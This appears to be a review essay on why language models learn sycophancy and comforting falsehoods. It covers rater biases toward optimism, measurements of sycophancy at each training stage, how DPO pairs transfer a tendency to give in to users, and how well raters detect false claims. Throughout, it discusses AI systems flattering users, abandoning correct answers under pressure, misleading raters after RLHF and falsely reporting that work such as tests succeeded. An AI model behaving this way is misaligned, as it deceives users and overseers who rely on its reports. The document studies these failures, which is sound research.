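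The optimism also improved judgements that should have had little to do with it. After the more optimistic message, 63 patients rated the doctor as trustworthy and 73 as able, compared with 39 and 50 after the less optimistic one. If raters of AI answers react like this, they could still favour the more hopeful reply when told to choose the more honest one. However, the patients could not independently check what either doctor said, so the hopeful doctor may simply have seemed to know of more options.

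The order of the videos, which has nothing to do with quality, affected scores about as much as the message did. The first doctor a patient saw had a median score of 23 and the second had 14, whatever they said. Tanco and colleagues balanced the order, so it does not explain the preference for optimism.

A doctor can also sound more or less hopeful about the same facts. Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*, showed 220 parents of children born very prematurely two conversations about an imaginary baby with a severe brain haemorrhage. The baby had a 50% chance of survival and, if it survived, a 50% chance of impairment. One doctor described the chances of survival and life without impairment, while the other described the risks of death and impairment.

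Most parents (89%) preferred the optimistic version. On a scale from 5 to 50, with higher scores better this time, they rated the optimistic doctor's compassion at 34.5 and the pessimistic doctor's at 14.9. The doctor's manner matched the wording, so body language may explain some of the gap. Parents who first saw the optimistic version also thought the prognosis was better, although both versions gave the same numbers. But they were more likely to remember the chance of survival correctly, and they felt better informed. An AI system that has to deliver bad news could likewise earn a higher rating by mentioning what remains possible, without saying anything false.

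Experience may weaken the preference for optimism. In *Do patients prefer optimistic or cautious psychiatrists?*, Priebe, Ramjaun and colleagues (2017) showed 200 patients in east London short videos of psychiatrists proposing a treatment. The optimistic psychiatrists were confident that it would remove all the patient's symptoms or sort out all their problems. The cautious ones could not promise any improvement but thought it might be worth trying. Patients answered four questions about each psychiatrist, such as whether they would trust them, and their answers were added up to a score between 4 and 16.

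| Patients | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Less than three months of mental health care | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| More than a year of care | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Priebe and colleagues had expected the long-term patients to prefer caution, because earlier treatments had probably disappointed them, but those patients showed no preference. Disappointment seems to have removed the optimistic psychiatrists' advantage without increasing trust in the cautious ones. However, the researchers did not record which treatments had failed, and the new and long-term patients may have differed in other ways. The optimistic script was also much more confident than the cautious one, so new patients may have responded to the confidence as well as the promise.

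If experience is the cause, ratings from people who have used an assistant for months and been misled by false reports may be less biased than ratings from newcomers. Crowdworkers might never get this experience, since they rarely find out whether the code worked or the diagnosis was right.

The penalty for bad news looks smaller in real consultations, where patients hear about their own illness. Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of "bad news" and "neutral/good news" on patients' perception*, collected ratings after 186 visits to a Swedish cancer clinic. Doctors who had given bad news received a median empathy score of 44 out of 50, compared with 48 for the others. Most scores were close to the maximum, which could hide a larger difference. Only 31 of the visits involved bad news, and the patients in the two groups had different cancers. The doctors may also have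 been less attentive when giving bad news, in which case the lower scores were partly deserved.

*Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 1,193 people with lung or bowel cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can extend life in such cases but does not cure the disease. In the survey, 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the bowel cancer patients did not report understanding this. Patients who rated their doctor's communication very favourably were more likely to hold the false belief that chemotherapy could cure them.

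We would expect this pattern if doctors earned good ratings by leaving false hope in place. But the survey can't show that they did, because hopeful patients might both overestimate the treatment and think well of the doctor. In a letter about the study, Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol also objected that patients who say a cure is likely may be expressing a positive attitude rather than their real estimate, so some of the apparent false beliefs may not have been beliefs. Thaler's experiment on political messages avoids part of this problem because its participants had money at stake.

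A second trial by Tanco, Azhar and colleagues, *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions*, tested what happens when hope turns out to be misplaced. In it, 128 cancer patients rated a more or a less optimistic doctor on video, learned that the patient in the story had done worse, and rated the doctor again. The doctors' compassion scores did not change significantly, but patients became less willing to choose the optimistic doctor for themselves or their families.

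After the bad outcome, patients' overall impression of the less optimistic doctor fell by 1.17 points, compared with a fall of 0.79 for the more optimistic one, even though the less optimistic doctor had given the more accurate warning. Ratings collected after the consequences are known may therefore still penalise an honest answer when the outcome is bad.

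## The view that ratings are mostly sound and the fault lies elsewhere

Even if some raters pick comforting falsehoods, assistants may have learned to produce them from something other than ratings. If a model already tells people what they want to hear before preference training, better ratings alone would not fix the problem. Defenders of raters can also argue that comfort sometimes makes an answer better. If so, a rater who recognises a kind falsehood and picks it anyway, which raises k in the small model, might not be making a mistake.

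### Sycophancy before preference training

The main evidence for the first argument comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. They measured sycophancy in each base model, which has only learned to continue text, then after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and again after preference training.

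They used three tests. In the first, SycEval, the model answers maths and medical questions and then receives objections to its answers. Each objection to a correct answer includes a specific wrong answer, sometimes supported by an invented journal article. The score is the share of objections that make the model drop a correct answer for a wrong one. In the opinion test, a user describes their background and views and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of replies that side with the user, so 50% is neutral. The third test, ELEPHANT, uses requests for advice, including posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. It measures how often the model validates the person's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the assumptions in the question.

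| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
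| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

In every row, the score after SFT is at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involved OLMo 3. That model's opinion score rose much more, from 81.8% to 93.5%, in a later stage that used rewards for answers a program could check. So agreement with users can grow without anyone expressing a preference for it.

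The 92% figure somewhat overstates the importance of the SFT stage, because a neutral model would score 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 points above after preference training, so SFT's share is 83%.

The averages also hide some large changes. In OLMo 3's replies to people the forum had found at fault, preference training raised the share that validated the writer's feelings from 74% to 88% and the share that avoided direct guidance from 66% to 84%, but lowered the share that accepted the writer's framing from 88% to 71%. Preference training seems to have made the model more soothing but also more likely to question the writer's story.

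### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to identify which training data caused the behaviour. A language model represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and researchers can sometimes find a direction in the vector space that corresponds to a trait. To find one for sycophancy, the team gave the model each of 450 items from the opinion test twice, once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the other answer. The two versions differed only in the final letter, A or B. The team averaged the difference between the model's internal states at that letter to get the direction, v.

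They then ran samples of the training data through the model and scored each example by

s = (a − μ) · v

Here a is the model's average internal state over the example's answer, and μ is the average of a across the training data for that family of models. The dot means the formula measures how far the example lies along v, so a positive score means the example is further in the sycophantic direction than average.

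To test whether the direction affected sycophancy, the researchers added it to the models' internal states while the models answered 20 prompts that invited flattery or false agreement. An AI judge's sycophancy rating, out of 100, rose from 23 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. The rating for OLMo 3 hardly changed (27.2 to 28.0).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and preference data had the same average score for SmolLM3, while SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3 and lower for OLMo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues argue from this that developers' choices of training data may matter more than human preferences.

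The scores are hard to trust because many of the highest-scoring datasets consist of maths problems, coding exercises or summaries. In a typical example from OLMo 3's top dataset, a beef farmer called Mr Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cows and decides to weigh his own herd. The answer explains how to calculate the change and contains no flattery. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples often contain named people and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful style. They also caution that a high score does not prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

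The amount of data is also a poor guide, because preference training uses the difference between two answers. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones. If the direction measures sycophancy, preference training was pushing towards sycophancy.

### No human rated the preference pairs

The preference data in this study came from an AI judge, not human raters. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) explains that for Tülu 3, GPT-4o scored several models' answers, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. *Tulu 3* (2024) had compared several AI judges and found that they produced similar results.

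For much of OLMo 3's data, nobody judged the individual answers. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers took the chosen answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming the larger model's answers would usually be better. They added pairs that a GPT model had judged. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), that model's developers reused the Tülu 3 pairs and added more from the same two Qwen models.

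These models were trained on preferences from AI systems and a rule about model size, so the results can't show whether human ratings would have made them more sycophantic. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is some evidence that human ratings could have this effect, but it isn't conclusive.

Human ratings may also have influenced the SFT stage indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of the SFT data, and that those models had already been through preference training. Hugging Face, for example, used Qwen3 32B to write some of SmolLM3's examples. Before its own preference training began, a new model could pick up a habit that an older assistant had learned from its raters.

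The ELEPHANT results fit this explanation. On the posts by people at fault, the base models validated the writer's feelings in 5% to 10% of replies, or 14% to 20% of coherent replies. After SFT, they did so in 56% to 74%. Human crowdworkers did so in only 7%. The soothing style therefore came with the SFT answers, and since the crowdworkers rarely replied that way, the models probably picked it up from other assistants. Raters may have encouraged it in those assistants, but the study cannot show whether they did.

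This argument is weaker for factual questions. Even before any supervised fine-tuning or preference training, the base models gave up correct answers after 59% to 78% of objections. These figures are rough because the models' replies were often malformed.

The study by Yang and colleagues includes one small sample of human choices, about 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies in which users had preferred one reply to the other. The preferred reply lay further along the sycophancy direction in 52% to 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. But Reddit users are not paid raters, and the doubts about the direction apply here too.

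### How sound comparisons can teach sycophancy

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same OLMo 3 model and found that preference training made it much more likely to abandon correct answers. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with phrases such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after preference training.

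The wording of the challenge may explain part of the disagreement with Yang's study. When Blank and colleagues used challenges that named a wrong answer, the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after preference training, so the rate had little room to rise. The SycEval objections always named an answer, but OLMo 3's scores on that test were well below 97%, so other differences between the tests must matter too.

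Training on the OLMo 3 preference data made the model give in to users more often, even though the comparisons looked mostly sound when researchers checked them. Out of roughly 260,000 pairs, they found only 11 in which a user corrected the model on a matter of fact, and none of these rewarded it for abandoning a correct answer. They also had an AI judge look for answers that endorsed a user's belief. When just one answer in a pair did so, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time if the belief was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

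The reason probably lies in how the training works. OLMo 3 used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which adjusts the model on the pairs themselves without training a separate reward model. DPO treats the following quantity as an answer's reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y) is that probability at the start, and β is a constant that controls the strength of the update. Suppose one model, C, wrote all the chosen answers and another, R, wrote all the rejected ones. The reward that best fits the choices is ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)), which is high for any answer that C is more likely to write than R is. Training therefore pushes the model towards everything that distinguishes C from R, including habits that can't be seen in any single pair.

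Qwen3 32B, which supplied the chosen answers in the original pair, gave in to the challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which supplied the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the new model gave in. With the original pair, the new model gave in more than a third of the time. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%, but the swap is not a remedy because it also cut the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58% to 39%.

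Tülu 3's rate of giving in, by contrast, fell from 11% to 7% during its original preference training, consistent with the drop in its SycEval score. When Blank and colleagues replaced its preference pairs with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%. Whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic seems to depend heavily on which models write the answers.

These results support the claim that sound judgements can coexist with a sycophantic model, but they contradict the claim that preference training adds little. Human raters could likewise prefer a stronger model's answers for good reasons, and if that model also gives in more easily, a new model could learn both traits. Removing bad comparisons might not help much. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour, and the model still gave in about as often.

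### Agreement as a side effect of taking in information

Some apparent sycophancy may come from a useful skill. An assistant should change its answer when a user supplies a new fact, but one that does this too readily will also accept the user's mistakes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this explanation on four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

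Researchers chose questions that the models had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a wrong answer, attributed to the user, a friend, a professor or a textbook. The models followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user, although they followed the user more often than an unnamed third party. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. They were also more likely to follow a source described as right 90% of the time than one described as right 20% of the time.

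In some trials, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the reply. This made little difference to how much the models agreed with the user, even though separate checks showed that they understood the instruction. If they had been trying to please the user, one might expect them to agree less in these trials. But a model that learned to agree because raters rewarded agreement might keep agreeing whoever was going to read the reply. The experiment therefore can't rule out ratings as the original cause.

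Reducing sycophancy may also make models more likely to reject correct suggestions. In another comparison, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. The lower rate is not necessarily better, because in half of the questions the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

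Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller models. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine each model's behaviour. The researchers chose 1,000 weights in each model that seemed to make it give in to users, and set them to zero. The models then gave in less often, and their general abilities stayed largely intact. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works, including accurate ones.

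This explanation covers only some comforting falsehoods. A false "All tests passed", for example, doesn't repeat anything the developer claimed. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that flattery and excessive emotional validation share a mechanism with deference on factual questions. All three tests in Yang's study measure how a model responds to a user's beliefs, feelings or assumptions, not whether it gives false good news about something the user can't check. A model could therefore score well on all three and still misreport its work.

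### When a falsehood is kind

The second argument in defence of raters is that some falsehoods help the person who hears them. In *Are Liars Ethical?* (2014), Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer found that people judged those who told prosocial lies, meaning lies told to benefit someone else, to be more moral than those who told the truth. Raters who share this common view might choose a gentle falsehood over a hurtful truth even when they know it is false. A high k would then reflect their values rather than a lapse in judgement.

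But a second paper by the same authors, *Prosocial Lies* (2015), gives a reason not to want this in an assistant. Levine and Schweitzer distinguished trust in a person's goodwill from trust in their honesty. Prosocial lies increased trust in goodwill, which they measured by how much money participants would pass to the other person. But the lies reduced trust in honesty, which they measured with a game in which a player could either rely on a partner's statement or check it. Someone who asks an assistant whether the tests passed needs to be able to trust its honesty.

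A false work report also fails as a prosocial lie because it doesn't benefit the developer, who may feel better briefly and then release broken software. The argument for a prosocial lie is stronger when nobody can act on the truth, such as when a grieving person asks whether a relative suffered. Raters who judge single answers may be thinking of cases like this, but training can spread the habit of telling comforting falsehoods to cases where the truth matters a great deal.

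In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model that it should basically never lie, and this includes white lies. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust much more widely. In the Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, OpenAI instructs its models by default not to mislead users, either by making untrue statements or by withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. It also tells them not to flatter users.

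These rules are stricter than the moral views that Levine and Schweitzer found. A rater who follows ordinary manners and rewards a white lie is being reasonable by their own standards, but is teaching the model to break its developer's rules. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers define helpfulness for themselves, which leaves room for this conflict. Even careful raters would need the developer to tell them which standard to apply.

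### Warm wording and false content

Both sets of rules allow a model to be warm. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude choose what to emphasise and frame things with compassion, as long as it does not mislead. A coding agent could write "The main bug is fixed, but two tests still fail. I've listed what I tried so that you don't have to repeat it." A useful standard for such a reply is whether it would lead the reader to believe anything false. By that standard, a reply that praised the fix and left out the two failures would be dishonest even if every sentence in it were true.

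Tests of sycophancy treat warmth differently. Blank and colleagues told their AI judge not to count praise or a warm tone as agreement unless the answer endorsed the user's belief. ELEPHANT counts emotional validation as sycophancy even when the reply contains no false statement. Some of the sycophancy that Yang's study found after SFT may therefore be harmless kindness, which makes the finding weaker evidence about where falsehoods come from. For the same reason, OLMo 3's replies to the people at fault may have improved during preference training, when they became more soothing but questioned the writer's framing more often.

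Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy* (2026) that training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. Raters who reward only a warm tone might therefore make an assistant less truthful, even if they never knowingly choose a false answer.

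## How well raters detect false claims

The detection rate, d, must be low if raters cannot check claims and high if their ratings are mostly sound. Researchers have measured d, or something close to it, for popular myths, news stories and AI-written research reports. The results depend heavily on how hard the claim is to judge and what the rater can consult.

### Persuasive answers about common myths

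Sharma and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers could tell a convincing falsehood from the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that sound can travel through a vacuum or that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a user stated the misconception and asked an AI assistant what it thought. Crowdworkers then chose between a paragraph that persuasively agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in total. They saw only the user's message and the two answers, and were told to pick the better answer without looking anything up.

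The raters usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The paper shows these rates only in a chart. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2, an Anthropic model, how likely each one was to be true. Claude 2 gave 76% of them less than a 1% chance. Most of the levels therefore contain claims with almost equally low probabilities, and only the top levels contain many that Claude 2 rated as at all plausible.

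The test was unusually hard in one respect, because the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each false answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, but did not select the truthful answers this way. They also warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. A rater who picked the supposedly false answer on one of those would have been right, and such items are probably more common among the harder ones.

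Sharma and colleagues also scored the answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the false answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right," 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest items the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the false answer's advantage over the bare correction seems to have come from including an argument, which the bare correction lacked. A terse but true report such as "Two tests failed" might score lower than a detailed false one for the same reason.

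This design largely separates raters' ability to check claims from the effect of flattery, because the raters were judging answers to someone else's mistaken beliefs. An answer that told the user "you're right" did not flatter the rater. Some raters may still have believed the same myths, and others may have thought that a good assistant should agree with its user. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether raters prefer comforting falsehoods, because the researchers grouped the myths by difficulty and not by how welcome they were. Some of the myths are reassuring, such as the one that moderate wine drinking is good for you, while others are alarming, such as the one that reading in the dark makes you go blind.

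The detection rate (d) depends on both the false answer's win rate and how often raters who miss the falsehood choose that answer (c). Suppose the false answer wins 30% of comparisons, and raters who notice a falsehood always reject it. Then d is 40% if the other raters choose at random (c = 0.5), but 57% if they favour the false answer (c = 0.7). Such a preference is plausible here because the researchers picked the false answers for their appeal.

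### Specialists checking AI-written text

Experts can miss many errors even in their own field. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt surest about. Among the claims, the researchers hid 143 whose accuracy they already knew. They had made 120 of these false by altering sentences from the reports, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence.

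Someone who called every hidden claim false would have scored 84%. The 60.8% also counts true claims, so it only sets limits on d, the detection rate. The specialists got 87 of the 143 claims right. At most 23 of those were true claims, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 false ones, or 53% to 73%.

This accuracy is low for people who knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to get full pay. After three more rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI systems, their accuracy reached 90.9%. Most of the errors could therefore be caught, but the specialists had not found the evidence on their own.

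Specialists also disagree about what counts as false. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience marked claims from AI answers about the news as true or false. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts reached 0.83 on an easier question, which was what type of source an answer had cited. Most of the disagreement about truth was over how strictly to read a claim. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly see a serious problem with the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most".

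Specialists were also instructed to mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true. Senior fact-checkers later reviewed over 200 claims that the specialists had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Comforting falsehoods often take this form, with a single word that turns a partial success into a complete one. The review covered only disputed claims, so the 60% figure is not the share of all falsehoods that the specialists missed.

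Crowdworkers seem to do worse than experts on AI-related rating tasks. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared crowdworkers' ratings of summaries with ratings by language models. Where the two disagreed, expert ratings were usually closer to the models', even when the models had little confidence in their answers. Partial training may not be enough. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees detected false AI statements with 55% accuracy, and 44.2% in complex clinical cases. Whether these rates are better than guessing depends on what share of the statements were false.

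People may mostly catch falsehoods that look bad. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had encountered an AI's false statements named poor content quality as the main sign. The students in the 2026 study mostly reported invented citations and facts. That study suggests flawed reasoning goes unnoticed because spotting it takes expertise. Surveys like these cannot count falsehoods that nobody noticed. A well-written false report of success would give readers few visible signs of error.

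### Crowds compared with professional fact-checkers

Lay raters look better in research on online misinformation, at least when many of them judge the same item. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, while 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles from only the headline and opening lines, in some cases with the publisher's name. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The average rating of 22 laypeople who saw the publisher's name correlated at 0.66 with the average of the three fact-checkers. The second correlation could be slightly higher partly because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's.

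In the same study, Allen and colleagues also compared ratings within pairs of articles, which is closer to the task of comparing two AI answers. In each pair, most of the fact-checkers had called one article true but not the other. The average rating of 26 laypeople was higher for the true article 86% of the time. This figure was at least 90% when all three fact-checkers had agreed about the articles, and between 74% and 78% when they had not.

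Averaging can make a group of raters much more accurate than its individual members. If 25 raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time. A reward model does something similar when it pools judgements from many similar pairs of outputs, each judged once. Scattered mistakes therefore matter much less than shared ones, such as a tendency to favour good news, which averaging would not remove.

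Other studies mostly support the finding that lay groups do well. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) reports several large crowdsourcing studies in which lay judgements of truthfulness often matched experts', though their quality depended on timing and the workers' experience. *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?* describes similar results from earlier experiments with statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. One exception is a 2021 study by Godel and colleagues, who asked people about articles soon after publication and found that crowds did worse than a journalist.

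### Whether searching online helps

Raters might do better if they could look things up. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had crowdworkers rate how misleading news articles were. One group only read each article, another also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third reviewed links the second group had found. The searchers' ratings came closest to those of professional journalists. The average rating from 16 or more searchers predicted another journalist's ratings better than the average from three journalists did.

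The extra work may also have selected more careful raters. The researchers had to assign 2,185 people to the search group to get 622 who passed the qualification test, compared with 1,530 for the group that only read.

But Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023) that searching can also make people believe false news. In five experiments, they measured by how many percentage points searching changed the share of people who called an article true.

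| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. As 2, but months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, with searching required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The changes for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 were too small to distinguish from chance. In experiment 1, about 30% of people who weren't prompted to search believed a false article, compared with about 36% of those who were. In experiment 2, 17.6% of people who had first judged a false article to be false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had first believed it changed their answer to false.

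When a rater chooses between two answers, the difference between the rise in belief in true articles and the rise in belief in false ones matters more than either rise alone. In experiments 1 and 5, people searched before giving a verdict, and belief in true articles rose more, which would slightly help a rater choose correctly. In the other three experiments, people searched after giving a verdict, and belief in false articles rose more. If the same holds for AI answers, raters should search before they form an opinion.

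The quality of search results seems to matter too. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included many unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among searches that included "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned unreliable results, while none of the others did. A rater who pastes an assistant's false claim into a search engine could also find pages that repeat it.

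These results are compatible with Resnick's because a group's average can rank articles well even if searching makes some individuals accept more false ones. Resnick and colleagues also required their workers to pass a quiz on the instructions. Searching can also reduce belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. Their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after the search.

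For difficult claims, though, a quick search may not be enough. Huang and colleagues tested four automated checkers that mostly rely on short extracts from search results, including SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. The checkers judged 52.5% to 58.5% of the claims correctly. Searching the web cannot help with many false reports about completed work, because no web page records whether the tests on a developer's machine passed.

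### Working conditions that make checking harder

Time limits how well raters can detect false claims. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people roughly 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an AI's answer was correct. After the model had gone through RLHF, the rate at which people approved wrong answers (1 − d) rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and 18.3% on programming tasks, although the model had become no better at either. So d depends on the model as well as the rater, and a value measured on one model may be too high for another that has trained longer on human approval.

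Careful checking takes much more time than most raters have. The DeepFact project spent over 400 expert-hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, and Huang and colleagues say checking a single claim can take hours. The crowdworkers in Hosking's experiment on confident answers had about three minutes to check two whole answers.

False claims are harder to detect in long answers. When Wilde and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026, the average answer about the news contained 11 to 19 checkable claims, depending on the model, and an AI judge rated 0.85% to 4.3% of the claims false. A rater comparing two answers might therefore face 20 to 40 claims, nearly all of them true.

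Suppose an answer contains 17 claims, one of them false, and the rater has time to check five at random. Even a rater who never misjudges a claim would catch the falsehood only 29% of the time. That is below the break-even rate of one third in the small model's example (c = 0.7, k = 0.1), so such raters would reward the falsehood. A sensible rater would check the most important or doubtful claims first, which should help unless the falsehood is among the more plausible claims.

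Working outside one's field lowers d further. Huang and colleagues warn that checking can become substantially harder even slightly outside a specialist's own area. Sharma and colleagues kept their raters off the internet partly to imitate having to judge answers on unfamiliar subjects.

Missing documents may matter most when raters judge an AI's report on its own work. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people caught 22% of the AI's wrong moves from its message alone and 70% when they could also see the board. A rater who reads "All tests passed" without the test log is likewise judging from the message alone.

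The rating form can also hide what raters do not know. Resnick and colleagues let people answer that they did not have enough information, but fewer than 3% of ratings used this option, even in the group that did no research. When raters can only choose the better of two answers, the form records a guess the same way as an informed choice.

Instructions also affect how many falsehoods raters report. Wilde and colleagues told specialists to mark ambiguous claims true, while Huang and colleagues counted a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it was contradicted or inconclusive. A rater could therefore notice a flaw in a claim and mark it true under the first rule but unsupported under the second.

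### Comparing the measurements

| Study | Who judged, and with what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poelitz and colleagues | Individuals with only the AI's message | Caught 22% of wrong moves |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Individuals who could also see the board | Caught 70% of wrong moves |
| Huang and colleagues | Specialists in their own field | 60.8% of claims right, 53% to 73% of false ones caught |
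| Huang and colleagues | The same specialists after reviewing AI evidence | 90.9% of claims right, at least 89% of false ones caught |
| *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* | Medical trainees | 55% accuracy, 44.2% in complex cases |
| Aslett and colleagues, experiment 1 | Individuals without a prompt to search | About 70% did not accept a false article |
| Aslett and colleagues, experiment 1 | Individuals encouraged to search | About 64% did not accept a false article |
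| Allen and colleagues | Average of 26 laypeople, from headlines, opening lines and publishers | Rated the true article higher in 86% of pairs |

Rows from the same study are the safest to compare. Across studies, the shares of falsehoods that people caught or did not accept measure roughly the same thing, but the claims are very different, and the news figures include people who could not decide. The accuracy figures also count mistakes about true claims, so they depend on the mix of true and false items. The 86% describes a group average, and a single layperson would probably do worse.

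Only one detection rate in the table, 22%, is below the small model's break-even rate. The people who produced it had only the AI's own account of its work to go on.

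## Whether people favour a pleasing claim even when they can judge its truth

Raters can reward a falsehood even when they catch it (k), and when they miss it, they may favour it because it is good news (c). Both tendencies are hard to measure because the message people want to hear is often also the one they expect or the better written one. Research on politics helps because the same sentence can be good news for a Democrat and bad news for a Republican.

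### Paying people to seem truthful

In 2021 Thaler ran an experiment with 750 American social media users, half leaning Democratic and half Republican. He made 375 of them senders and 375 receivers. Receivers read factual questions on which the parties disagree and stated how likely each answer was. One question gave the rate of violent felonies among US citizens in Texas, 213 per 100,000, and asked whether the rate among undocumented immigrants was higher or lower. A sender, who had learned the right answer, then chose whether to send the receiver a true or a false message about it. Finally, the receiver rated the chance that the message was true, and could earn more by rating accurately.

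Some senders earned more when receivers rated their messages as more likely to be true, while the pay of others did not depend on ratings. The senders paid for higher ratings sent false messages 7.3 percentage points more often than the others, an increase of about a third. Among those paid for higher ratings, 21% never sent a false message, compared with 43% of the others.

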